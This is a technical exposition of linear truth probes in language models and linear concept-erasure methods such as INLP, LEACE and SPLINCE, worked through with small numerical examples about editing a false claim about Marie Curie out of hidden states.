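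Suppose that truth adds (0, 1) to a hidden state and falsehood subtracts it. Another feature, such as whether the statement is about Europe, adds or subtracts (2, 1). The true statements are then at (2, 2) and (−2, 0), and the false ones at (2, 0) and (−2, −2). The difference of means is (0, 2), which is the direction of truth. It is a poor classifier, because it gives the true statement at (−2, 0) and the false one at (2, 0) the same score. Logistic regression finds the direction (−1, 2), which gives both true statements a score of 2 and both false ones −2.

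But the probe's direction, (−1, 2), is worse for editing statements than (0, 2), even though it classifies them better. Adding (0, 2) to the false European statement at (2, 0) gives (2, 2), the true European statement. Moving the false statement along (−1, 2) until the probe's score reaches 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), which is 0.6 × (2, 1) + (0, 1). The statement now counts as true, but it has lost 40% of the component, (2, 1), that marked it as European.

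### What adding the direction did

Marks and Tegmark tested their directions on statements about Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, then a new statement and the words "This statement is:". They added θ to the hidden states at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. In the table, 0 means the model's answer didn't change, and 1 means it labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true statements true (or the reverse). The figures are for the 13-billion-parameter model.

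| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

None of the training statements were about Spanish, so the first row is strong evidence that the direction represents more than facts about cities. However, the direction in the third row comes from text that states no facts and ends in either a very likely word or an unlikely one. It classifies truth badly in general, yet adding it changed most of the answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be more probable (the correlation is 0.95). A direction can therefore change a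 model's answers without representing truth itself.

Even in the first row, the edit makes the model label a false statement like "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true. It leaves "goat" in place, so it does not remove the claim.

### Statements with "not"

A probe for falsehoods should not flag the true sentence "Curie did not win three Nobel Prizes." Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that probes of the time could not reliably do this. They trained small neural networks on the hidden states of a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. These networks classified scientific statements with 81 to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer, but scored only 37 to 41% on negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training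 data raised this to between 53 and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

One candidate is association. The associated words "Paris" and "France" appear in both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, set out to build a detector that also handles negation. According to *Truth is Universal*, true and false statements separate within a plane, which two directions span. One is a general truth direction, t_G. The other, t_P, reverses when the statement is negated. Write τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the part of the hidden state that depends on truth is

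τ t_G + τπ t_P.

The step from false to true is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, the two steps are at right angles, so a probe trained on affirmative statements can't tell true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe systematically misclassifies negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G. The resulting detector classified simple statements with 94% accuracy.

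Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the language models, not the probes, cause the failure on negation. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable model.

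These counts depend on a lenient standard, because Bao and colleagues treat any AUROC above 0.5 as success. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A probe at 0.52 would pass, although it would be useless to an editor. The standard would also reject a probe at 0.05, which separates the statements almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

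The choice of layer matters too. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative statements about cities at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, but by the middle layers it classified them well. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that t_G accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues examined layer 12, so their plane seems to capture one stage of the model's processing. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for the base version of this model, which may explain some of the base model's failures.

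So in a capable model, at a late enough layer, a probe can probably tell the true denial from the false claim.

### How a truth direction can arise

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model simple enough to show where a truth direction might come from. Its input is a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, for example "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In some training sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that can detect a wrong first attribute can therefore better predict the second.

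Suppose the sequence begins "France, Rome".

1. At the second subject, the model adds up contributions from the two earlier words.
2. "France" contributes the attribute that the model has memorised for it, +Paris, and also −France. "Rome" contributes the subject it belongs to, +Italy, and also −Rome.
3. Nothing cancels, so four terms remain. If the sequence had begun "France, Paris", the second word would have contributed +France and −Paris, and everything would have cancelled.
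4. The model divides the whole vector by its length. The leftover terms make a false sequence's vector longer, so the division shrinks the rest of it more.

Suppose each leftover term has size 1 and every vector also has a fixed component of size 1. The true vector then has length 1 and the false one has length √5. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the fixed component at 1 for true sequences but reduces it to 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe could not do this without the division.

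A version of the model that learned all its parameters memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training. The truth direction appeared suddenly around batch 7,500.

The training data is based on the assumption that falsehoods come in groups. Ravfogel and colleagues found some support for this in annotated news articles, where two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. Llama-3-8B also behaves as if falsehoods come in groups. Its probability for the correct last word of a factual statement was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to every hidden state in one layer tended to raise that probability again. This is closer to correction than Marks and Tegmark's edit was, since the model becomes more likely to state something true. But the method added the same vector at every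 position, so it didn't need to identify the false sentences and couldn't have done so.

The leftover terms in step 3 would be more useful to an editor than the truth direction. −France, +Paris, +Italy and −Rome identify the false claim's subject, the answer it gives and the right answer. The truth direction reflects only how much longer these terms made the vector. Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that large models use exactly this mechanism, and their toy model covers only one kind of fact. Still, the toy model shows that a hidden state can contain details of an error that the truth direction leaves out.

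### One bit for the whole sentence

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" is false as a whole because a conjunction is true only if both of its parts are. The whole would also be false if only the birthplace were wrong, or if both parts were, so its truth value doesn't identify which part is false. If all four combinations of true and false are equally likely, the truth value of the whole provides, on average, only 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify the combination.

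A truth direction also contains nothing about what the false part of the sentence says. If the same vector turns false statements about cities and about Spanish words into true ones, it cannot contain anything specific to either topic. Deleting a claim about prizes requires a vector specific to prizes, so a more universal truth direction is less useful for this.

Real truth directions are not fully universal, which can sometimes help the editor locate the false claim. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They found some directions that work for all five types and others that work for one type but are close to chance on the rest. In a sentence that joins a claim about Frodo to a claim about boiling water, a direction specific to fiction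 might show that the error is in the part about Frodo, but it couldn't show which of two claims about Curie's life is false. Ying and colleagues also report that the specific directions were better at steering the model towards correct answers, while the general one made its answers slightly worse.

Probes trained on single statements transfer to conjunctions, which join two statements with "and". In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes all scored above 0.5 on conjunctions and on disjunctions, which join two statements with "or". They did notably better on conjunctions for three of the topics. Bao and colleagues say the task requires a model to judge both statements and then apply the "and" or the "or".

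It may require less than that. Suppose each clause scores +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and the hidden state at the full stop contains only the sum of these scores.

| Birthplace | Prizes | First score, s₁ | Second score, s₂ | Sum | Difference, s₁ − s₂ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Two | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Warsaw | Three | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Paris | Two | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
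| Paris | Three | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |

A threshold of 1 on the sum picks out the sentences in which both clauses are true, and a threshold of −1 picks out those in which at least one is. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The true conjunctions have a sum of 2 and the false ones 0 or −2, while the true disjunctions have 2 or 0 and the false ones −2. In both cases every true sentence outranks every false one, so the plain sum would get a perfect AUROC even if the model ignored the difference between "and" and "or". A better test would use one true clause and one false clause, join them once with "and" and once with "or", and check whether the probe calls only the second sentence true. (The sum alone also predicts equally good results for both, so something else must explain the weaker ones for "or". Bao and colleagues suggest that the model finds disjunctions harder to interpret.)

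The important rows for the editor are the middle two, which have the same sum but have the false claim in different places. The difference s₁ − s₂ would tell them apart, and a linear probe can compute it as easily as the sum if the hidden state keeps the two scores along separate directions. If the model has already added the scores together, no probe can recover the difference.

### "Exactly one is false"

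Before removing a single claim, an editor might want to confirm that only one is false. A weighted sum of the two clause scores cannot show this. With weights a and b, the sums are a − b and b − a in the middle rows of the table, and a + b and −a − b in the outer rows. Both pairs average 0, and a threshold could separate the middle rows from the outer rows only if their averages differed. The probe needs another feature, such as the product in the last column, which is −1 when exactly one clause is false and 1 otherwise.

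Counting statements pose a similar difficulty. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Such a statement is false if the count is too low or too high. Probes trained on single facts transferred well to conjunctions but poorly to these statements. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so their truth is partly readable, but one trained on a two-city version got only 0.57. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that sentence length contributed.

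The product feature corresponds to exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Bürger and colleagues' t_P is an example, as it depends on whether exactly one of "true" and "negated" applies. A question about *Truth is Universal* relates this to work by Samuel Marks, who found that language models often represent XORs even where they have no obvious use for them. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about cities, half of which contained "not", and ran them through Llama-2-13B. A linear probe at the full stop could tell almost perfectly whether the text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not".

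A probe that uses only the two features gets 75% accuracy on this task, because it can classify three of the four combinations correctly. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe no longer exceeded 75%, so the result depends on something the model learned. But another researcher ran a similar experiment on product reviews with a different model and reported at most 75%.

One possible explanation for the finding is interference, in which the model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Rohin Shah, whose prediction prompted the experiment, expects XORs to be weaker than the basic features, and weaker still when they combine more than two. In Marks's data, the XOR did account for much less of the variation than either basic feature.

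This matters for subtraction. If the four average hidden states (with and without "Alice", with and without "not") formed a parallelogram, the two states with exactly one feature would have the same sum as the other two. By the argument about averages above, no linear probe could then separate the two pairs. So wherever an XOR probe succeeds, the parallelogram test fails and the interaction term is not zero. An editor could use the XOR feature to detect that exactly one of these claims is false, but the feature is also evidence that the claims don't simply add up.

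Marks's features were whether particular words were present, and the truth values of two separate clauses might behave differently. Even if a model did represent the XOR of those truth values, the XOR would be the same in both middle rows of the table. An editor could use it to confirm that exactly one claim is false, but would still have to find out which one.

### Reading truth clause by clause

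The language models discussed here process text from left to right, so each hidden state depends only on the text up to its position. This suggests reading the truth direction at more than one point in a sentence. Marks and Tegmark note that models tend to store information about a clause at the punctuation that ends it, although their largest model did so less consistently. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and she won three Nobel Prizes", a probe could read the direction at the comma and again at the full stop.

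If the reading is true at the comma and false at the full stop, the error must be in the second clause. If the reading is false at the comma, the conjunction is false whatever comes next, so a reading at the full stop that covers the whole sentence can't show whether the second clause is true. The method would then find the first false claim but not any later ones. It also assumes that the clause ends at the comma. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is true, but it becomes false if the sentence continues with ", Indiana".

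*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains a linear probe to detect hallucinations, facts that a model has invented, at individual tokens. The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity, such as a name or a date. The training labels apply to whole entities and mark an entity as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or is insufficient. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, so a name whose three tokens get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 scores 0.9.

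This is the closest existing approach to locating a false claim inside a text, but it marks entities rather than claims. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses similar training data and lists its categories as persons, organisations, locations, dates and citations. "Three" belongs to none of these. The Nobel Prize exists and Curie won it, so the probe might have nothing to mark in the Curie sentence. In "Curie was born in Paris and studied in Warsaw", it could at best mark both cities. The editor would have to work out that the claim to remove is that she was born in Paris, not that she ever lived there.

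The same paper explains that researchers label entities anyway because splitting a text into separate claims breaks the link between the labels and the tokens. The claim that Curie won three Nobel Prizes uses the first two words of the sentence and the last four, and it shares "Marie Curie" with a true claim. If a probe gave "Curie" a high score for falsehood, the score wouldn't show which claim was wrong.

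### Context changes the reading

Separate readings are useful only if each depends on its own clause. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with pairs of sentences, such as the premise that four children are playing in some water and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The premise should raise the probe's score for the hypothesis, and the probes generally did respond to such premises. But unrelated premises often changed the score too. When the researchers then moved a premise's hidden state along the truth direction, the hypothesis moved the same way.

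The truth of one claim should affect the score of another when the first is evidence for the second. When the claims are independent, as the two about Curie are, this influence can cause errors. A false first clause could lower the score of a true second one, much as false sentences made Llama-3-8B less likely to continue with a true statement. Editing the truth value of one clause could also change the next clause.

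*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a statement a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. General knowledge unrelated to the conversation is mostly unaffected. This is a problem for editing out a false claim, because the disputed claim is usually the one under discussion.

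Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the same statements without the question. An editor therefore needs to train the probe on text in the same format as the text it will judge.

Role-play is a harder test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to identify the false answers, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison resembles the editor's task more than most tests do, since the claims in a sentence also share a context. A probe that does well when true and false claims come from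 different contexts may be detecting that a passage as a whole looks unreliable. That is enough for some purposes, such as flagging any conversation that contains a falsehood, the goal in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), where the output is again one bit for the whole conversation.

An editor can avoid much of this interference by splitting the sentence into claims, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes," and giving each to the model separately. Truth probes work best on short factual statements like these. The editor can also use the original sentence to check the probe. Hänni and five colleagues propose looking for a truth feature that obeys all the rules of logic, extending an earlier method that required only that a statement and its negation get opposite values. By those rules, the whole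 sentence is true only if both claims are, so a probe that labeled the sentence true but one of the claims false would be unreliable. They had not tested the idea when they proposed it.

This procedure has a good chance of identifying the claim about the prizes as the false one. But most of the work is splitting the sentence correctly and replacing any pronouns, which someone has to do by editing the text. The hidden states used to detect the error come from a run of the model without the words about Warsaw, so they can be used to identify which claim to remove, but not which part of the full sentence's hidden states represents it.

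## Erasing information with linear projections

Concept erasure offers a statistical way to find the part of a vector that represents a claim. Researchers label many vectors by whether they have some property, then compute a map that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to predict the label. They have mostly tried to remove gender, for example so that a classifier screening job applications can't depend on it. To edit claims, one could use the same methods with a label such as "contains the claim that Curie won three Nobel Prizes" or "contains a falsehood".

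### From many projections to one

Orthogonal negation in search engines projects out the vector of a word that the user names. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) instead use labelled data to learn which directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the labelled property, projects the classifier's direction out of every vector, and trains a new classifier on the result. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

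The four statements used earlier to compare truth directions show why one round may not be enough. The true statements are at (2, 2) and (−2, 0), the false ones are at (2, 0) and (−2, −2), and whether a statement is about Europe determines if (2, 1) is added or subtracted. The first classifier finds the direction (−1, 2). Projecting it out moves the true statements to (2.4, 1.2) and (−1.6, −0.8), and the false ones to (1.6, 0.8) and (−2.4, −1.2). A new classifier can still get three of the four right, so INLP runs a second round. That round removes the only remaining direction, which also erases all the information about Europe.

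Projecting out the difference between the two groups' averages, (0, 2), works in one step. The true and false statements both move to (2, 0) and (−2, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared this approach with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

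Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, explain why INLP can remove more than necessary. Their method, RLACE, alternates between two steps. One adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower its loss, and the other adjusts a projection P, which may remove at most k directions, to raise that loss:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ).

Here xₙ is a vector and yₙ is its label. If the classifier is a linear regression, the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the label. INLP first removes the direction of the regression's weights, which generally point in a different direction. In the example, the covariance points along (0, 1) and the weights along (−1, 2). Classification has no such exact solution, and the set of allowed projections is hard to search because a mixture of two projections is usually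 not a projection. RLACE therefore searches over mixtures as well.

### When a linear classifier has nothing to use

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", replaces this search with a formula. The formula depends on an exact condition for linear guardedness. Let X be a vector and Z a label that is 1 or 0. X linearly guards Z if, for any convex loss, such as squared error, no linear predictor b + w · X has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This holds exactly when the vectors labelled 1 and those labelled 0 have the same average, or equivalently, when every component of X has zero covariance with Z.

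1. Suppose both groups have the average μ. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction (Jensen's inequality). The average prediction is b + w · μ in both groups, so always predicting b + w · μ does at least as well as the original predictor.
2. Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant. Small changes to b or w then can't reduce the loss, so the derivatives are zero. Write g₁ and g₀ for the two groups' average derivatives with respect to the prediction, weighted by group size. The derivative for b gives g₁ + g₀ = 0, and the one for w gives g₁μ₁ + g₀μ₀ = 0. Together they give g₁(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0. With the loss used in logistic regression, g₁ is not zero, so the averages must be equal.
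3. If p is the share of vectors labelled 1, the covariance of X and Z is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). It is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

The guarantee is about loss rather than accuracy. Suppose two vectors with the label are at −1 and 1 on a line, and two without it are at 0. Both groups average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies three of the four vectors correctly. Logistic regression wouldn't find that threshold, because its loss is lowest when it gives every vector the same score.

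### The smallest edit that works

Many maps make the averages equal, including one that sends every vector to zero. LEACE is the affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant shift) that does so while minimising the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W whitens the vectors, so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the label. The same map is also the smallest edit under every other measure of distance that comes from an inner product.

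For a label with two values, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the group averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. If Σ has an inverse, then

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

LEACE thus uses one direction, w, to measure how much to remove, and removes it along another, δ. In the example, w is the classifier's direction (−1, 2) and δ is the difference of means (0, 2). LEACE moves both European statements to (2, 1) and both others to (−2, −1). This erases the information about truth and keeps the whole contribution of Europe, (2, 1), which projecting out (0, 2) reduced to (2, 0). The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection.

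A map like this is an oblique projection, meaning the part it removes need not be at right angles to the part it keeps. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that projecting out the difference of means is the same as LEACE if the vectors average zero and vary equally in every direction. Embeddings don't generally meet these conditions.

To erase parts of speech from BERT's hidden states, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds. Even after INLP, a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. In another test, LEACE erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. A linear classifier could then predict gender no better than chance, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

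*LEACE* also describes a way to erase a property at every layer of a language model. The method computes the map for one layer and applies it before computing the next, because each edit changes the hidden states that follow. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An orthogonal method that ignores correlations between features did more damage, raising the loss to 3.24, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Much of the damage from LEACE probably reflects how heavily the model relies on parts of speech. A single claim is a far narrower target, and *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts.

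### Protecting a chosen signal

LEACE makes a small edit, but it doesn't know which parts of the vector matter to the user. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the covariance with an unwanted label z zero and keeps the covariance with a wanted label y exactly as it was:

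PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

Among the maps that satisfy both conditions, the method uses the one that changes the vectors least. An editor could use z to label whether a sentence makes the prize claim and y to label whether it makes the birthplace claim. The map would then preserve the average difference between sentences with and without the birthplace claim. With two such labels, a map can satisfy both conditions unless the vectors' covariances with z and y point along the same line.

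The extra requirement matters less if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited vectors. Holstege and colleagues prove that, without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the classifier makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. Both methods remove the same direction, and an invertible linear map converts one method's edited vectors into the other's. SPLINCE is more useful when the model that uses the vectors is not retrained, for example when the later layers of a language model process an edited hidden state.

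### What each label can achieve

The natural label to erase with LEACE is whether a sentence contains the claim that Curie won three Nobel Prizes. LEACE fits one map to the whole collection and applies it to every sentence, including those that never mention prizes. It ensures only that sentences with and without the claim have the same average embedding afterwards, so it doesn't generally produce the embedding that a particular sentence would have without the claim.

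A variant of LEACE for cases where the label of each vector is known makes this easy to see. For a label z of 1 or 0, it reduces to

x′ = x − (z − p)δ.

If a quarter of the sentences make the prize claim, the variant subtracts 0.75δ from those sentences and adds 0.25δ to the others. Both groups then have the same mean, the overall average, so a sentence without the claim moves towards the sentences that make it. For deletion, it makes more sense to subtract all of δ from the sentences with the claim and leave the others unchanged. This is ordinary subtraction of a shift averaged over many sentences, and it removes the claim exactly only if the claim shifts every sentence by the same vector.

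δ also contains everything else that differs between the groups on average. If most sentences with the claim are about scientists and most without it are not, subtracting δ also removes some of what marks a sentence as being about a scientist. The editor can reduce this problem by writing each sentence twice, once with the claim and once without it.

Truth-mark erasure uses the label "contains a falsehood". As in the example of the toy vector (1, 3, −1), this can erase some of the content without removing the false claim.

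Neither label is suited to correction, which has to replace a false claim with a true one. Gaintseva and colleagues distinguish this kind of switch from erasure. For a label that divides the whole collection in two, their formula subtracts twice as much as LEACE does, which reverses the covariance with the label instead of making it zero. Suppose half the sentences contain "two prizes", half contain "three prizes", and the vector shift between them is always the same. The formula then turns "three" into "two", but it also turns "two" into "three", so it would make the true sentences false. MidSteer, their more general method, can change "three" into "two" without also doing the reverse.

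### Two claims with overlapping vectors

Even when the editor knows a claim's direction, the result depends on which operation they use to remove the claim. Let c₁ = (1, 0) be the vector of the prize claim and c₂ = (0.6, 0.8) that of the birthplace claim, and suppose the sentence's vector is their sum, s = (1.6, 0.8). Correctly deleting the prize claim should leave c₂.

| Operation | Result | What the editor must know |
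|---|---|---|
| Subtract c₁ | (0.6, 0.8) | The exact contribution c₁ |
| Project out c₁ | (0, 0.8) | The direction of c₁ |
| Set the c₁ score to zero and keep the c₂ score | (0, 2) | Both directions |
| Project obliquely along c₁ onto c₂ | (0.6, 0.8) | Both directions |

Orthogonal projection fails because the two claims overlap. The birthplace claim has a component of 0.6 along c₁, and the projection removes that component along with the prize claim.

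In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts to find out which ones an image classifier relies on. The third operation follows their formula. A score here is a dot product with a claim's vector. The sentence has a score of 1.6 for each claim. The edited vector must have a score of 0 for c₁ and 1.6 for c₂, which gives (0, 2). Both target scores are wrong for removing c₁ and keeping c₂. The vector c₂ alone has a score of 0.6 for c₁, because the claims overlap, and 1 for itself. The extra 0.6 in the sentence's score for c₂ came from c₁, the prize claim.

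The oblique projection avoids this mistake by splitting the sentence into multiples of the two vectors, s = 1 × c₁ + 1 × c₂, and dropping the first term. In this plane it sends any vector (x, y) to (0.75y, y). The result doesn't depend on how strongly the sentence expresses the prize claim. If the claim contributed 2c₁, the sentence would be at (2.6, 0.8), and the projection would still return (0.6, 0.8), while subtracting c₁ would leave (1.6, 0.8). But a real sentence contains much more than two claims, and removing one of them exactly requires a measuring direction at right angles to everything that should stay.

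Under ideal conditions, LEACE can find that direction from labelled sentences. Suppose the two claims occur independently, the prize claim appears in half of the sentences, and nothing else varies. Then δ equals c₁, and w is at right angles to c₂. LEACE moves s to (1.1, 0.8), which is c₂ plus half of c₁, because it sets the amount of c₁ to its average across all sentences. Subtracting another half of c₁ from every edited vector gives c₂ for this sentence. So the editor doesn't need to know either vector in advance, provided that the embeddings are additive and the claims occur independently.

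### What remains within groups

In ordinary text, claims about the same person tend to occur together. Suppose that 80% of the sentences with the prize claim also make the birthplace claim, compared with 20% of those without it. The difference between the group averages is then c₁ + 0.6c₂, and LEACE removes this direction instead of c₁. Only one dimension is left in the example. With a suitable choice of scale, the sentences have these positions along it:

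| Claims in the sentence | Position after erasure | Share of sentences with the prize claim | Share of sentences without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | – | 80% |
| Prizes only | −0.6 | 20% | – |
| Birthplace only | 1 | – | 20% |
| Both | 0.4 | 80% | – |

Both groups average 0.2, so the erasure meets its guarantee. But among sentences that mention Curie's birthplace, it is still possible to tell which ones make the prize claim, because their value is 0.4 and the others' is 1. Deletion should be judged by this comparison, since the edited sentence should be indistinguishable from the same sentence without the claim.

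Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem when they introduced INLP. Gender might be hidden across a whole dataset but still be detectable among the nurses. In some experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable for linear erasure whenever the two labels are associated. In terms of the Curie example, their argument uses the identity

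Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)K₀ + qK₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of sentences that make the birthplace claim. The subscript 0 marks sentences without that claim, and 1 marks sentences with it. Within each group, K is the covariance of the vector with the prize label, ρ is the share of sentences that make the prize claim, and m is the average vector. Erasure makes the left side zero. If the claims are associated and the birthplace claim still changes the average vector, the last term is not zero, so K₀ and K₁ can't both be zero. SPLINCE has the same problem because it is designed to keep the difference between m₁ and m₀.

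Making the claims independent, for example by writing every sentence both with and without the prize claim, removes the last term. Some leakage can remain even then, because LEACE erases only one direction for a two-valued label and so can't remove both K₀ and K₁ if they point in different directions. This happens when the prize claim shifts the vector one way in sentences about Curie's birthplace and another way in other sentences. The parallelogram test also fails in that case.

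He and colleagues measured the leakage in images. They used 19,237 chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung and for a chest tube, a treatment that the hospital might want to keep private. After LEACE, a linear classifier trained and tested on the data used for the erasure had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for detecting the tube. But on new patients, a classifier that also received the diagnosis reached 0.771 for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.870 on the original embeddings.

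Much of the 0.771 came from nonlinear classifiers, which LEACE isn't designed to stop. A linear classifier reached 0.606. To separate this leakage from errors due to limited data, the researchers also fitted LEACE on the same embeddings that the attacker would receive. The linear classifier then reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. So the leakage that the proof predicts is real but fairly weak in this case.

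Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the difference within each diagnosis group, and in the same test it reduced the linear classifier's scores to 0.502 and 0.483. It also preserved more information about the diagnosis than LEACE did. A linear classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. In the Curie example, TC-LEACE would remove c₁ and leave the birthplace claim readable. But someone would have to specify which other claim to protect, and a sentence may contain several. The method also needs enough examples with and without the removed property in each group. In the chest X-ray data, one group had only about 100 images with a tube from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions.

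### Counting rounds doesn't measure a claim

A property that INLP needs 35 rounds to hide may not occupy 35 directions, although the 2020 paper on INLP describes gender in word vectors as spread over "dozens to hundreds" of directions. If a claim were spread that widely, a single subtraction would be unlikely to remove it.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inference is wrong. In the example of the four statements about Europe, subtracting half of the first number from the second moves the true statements to (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and the false ones to (2, −1) and (−2, −1). This loses no information, because adding the half back restores the original vectors. Yet INLP now finishes in one round, with the direction (0, 1), instead of two.

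Jin and colleagues prove a general version for the vector (S + aN, N), where S determines the label and N is unrelated noise. Setting the first number to zero removes the label completely for any value of a, so removing one dimension is enough. Repeated erasure takes one round if a is 0 and two rounds otherwise. For a property with two components, the number of removed dimensions rises from two to four, which is the entire space in their construction.

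They also tested this on finite data, with a stopping rule taken from research on video models. With 4,000 samples, erasure stopped after one round in all 20 runs when a was 0. For each of five values of a from 0.5 to 2, it took at least two rounds in all 20 runs. At 0.25 it stopped after one, so a weak correlation may not affect the number of rounds in practice. LEACE avoids the problem because it accounts for the covariance of the vectors. It gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a change of coordinates.

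### Nonlinear recovery

Linear predictors can't detect a property when the groups with and without it have equal averages, but the groups can still differ in other ways. In the example with labelled vectors at −1 and 1 and unlabelled ones at 0, a classifier that uses the absolute value is always right. Real embeddings contain such differences too. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word vectors fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

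He and colleagues found a similar gap in photographs of faces. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones from the embeddings of four image encoders, using 85 pairs of attributes. On new faces, linear classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. None of these tests involved single claims, but there is no obvious reason a claim would be better hidden. A language model is nonlinear, so its later layers might recover a claim that a linear probe can no longer detect.

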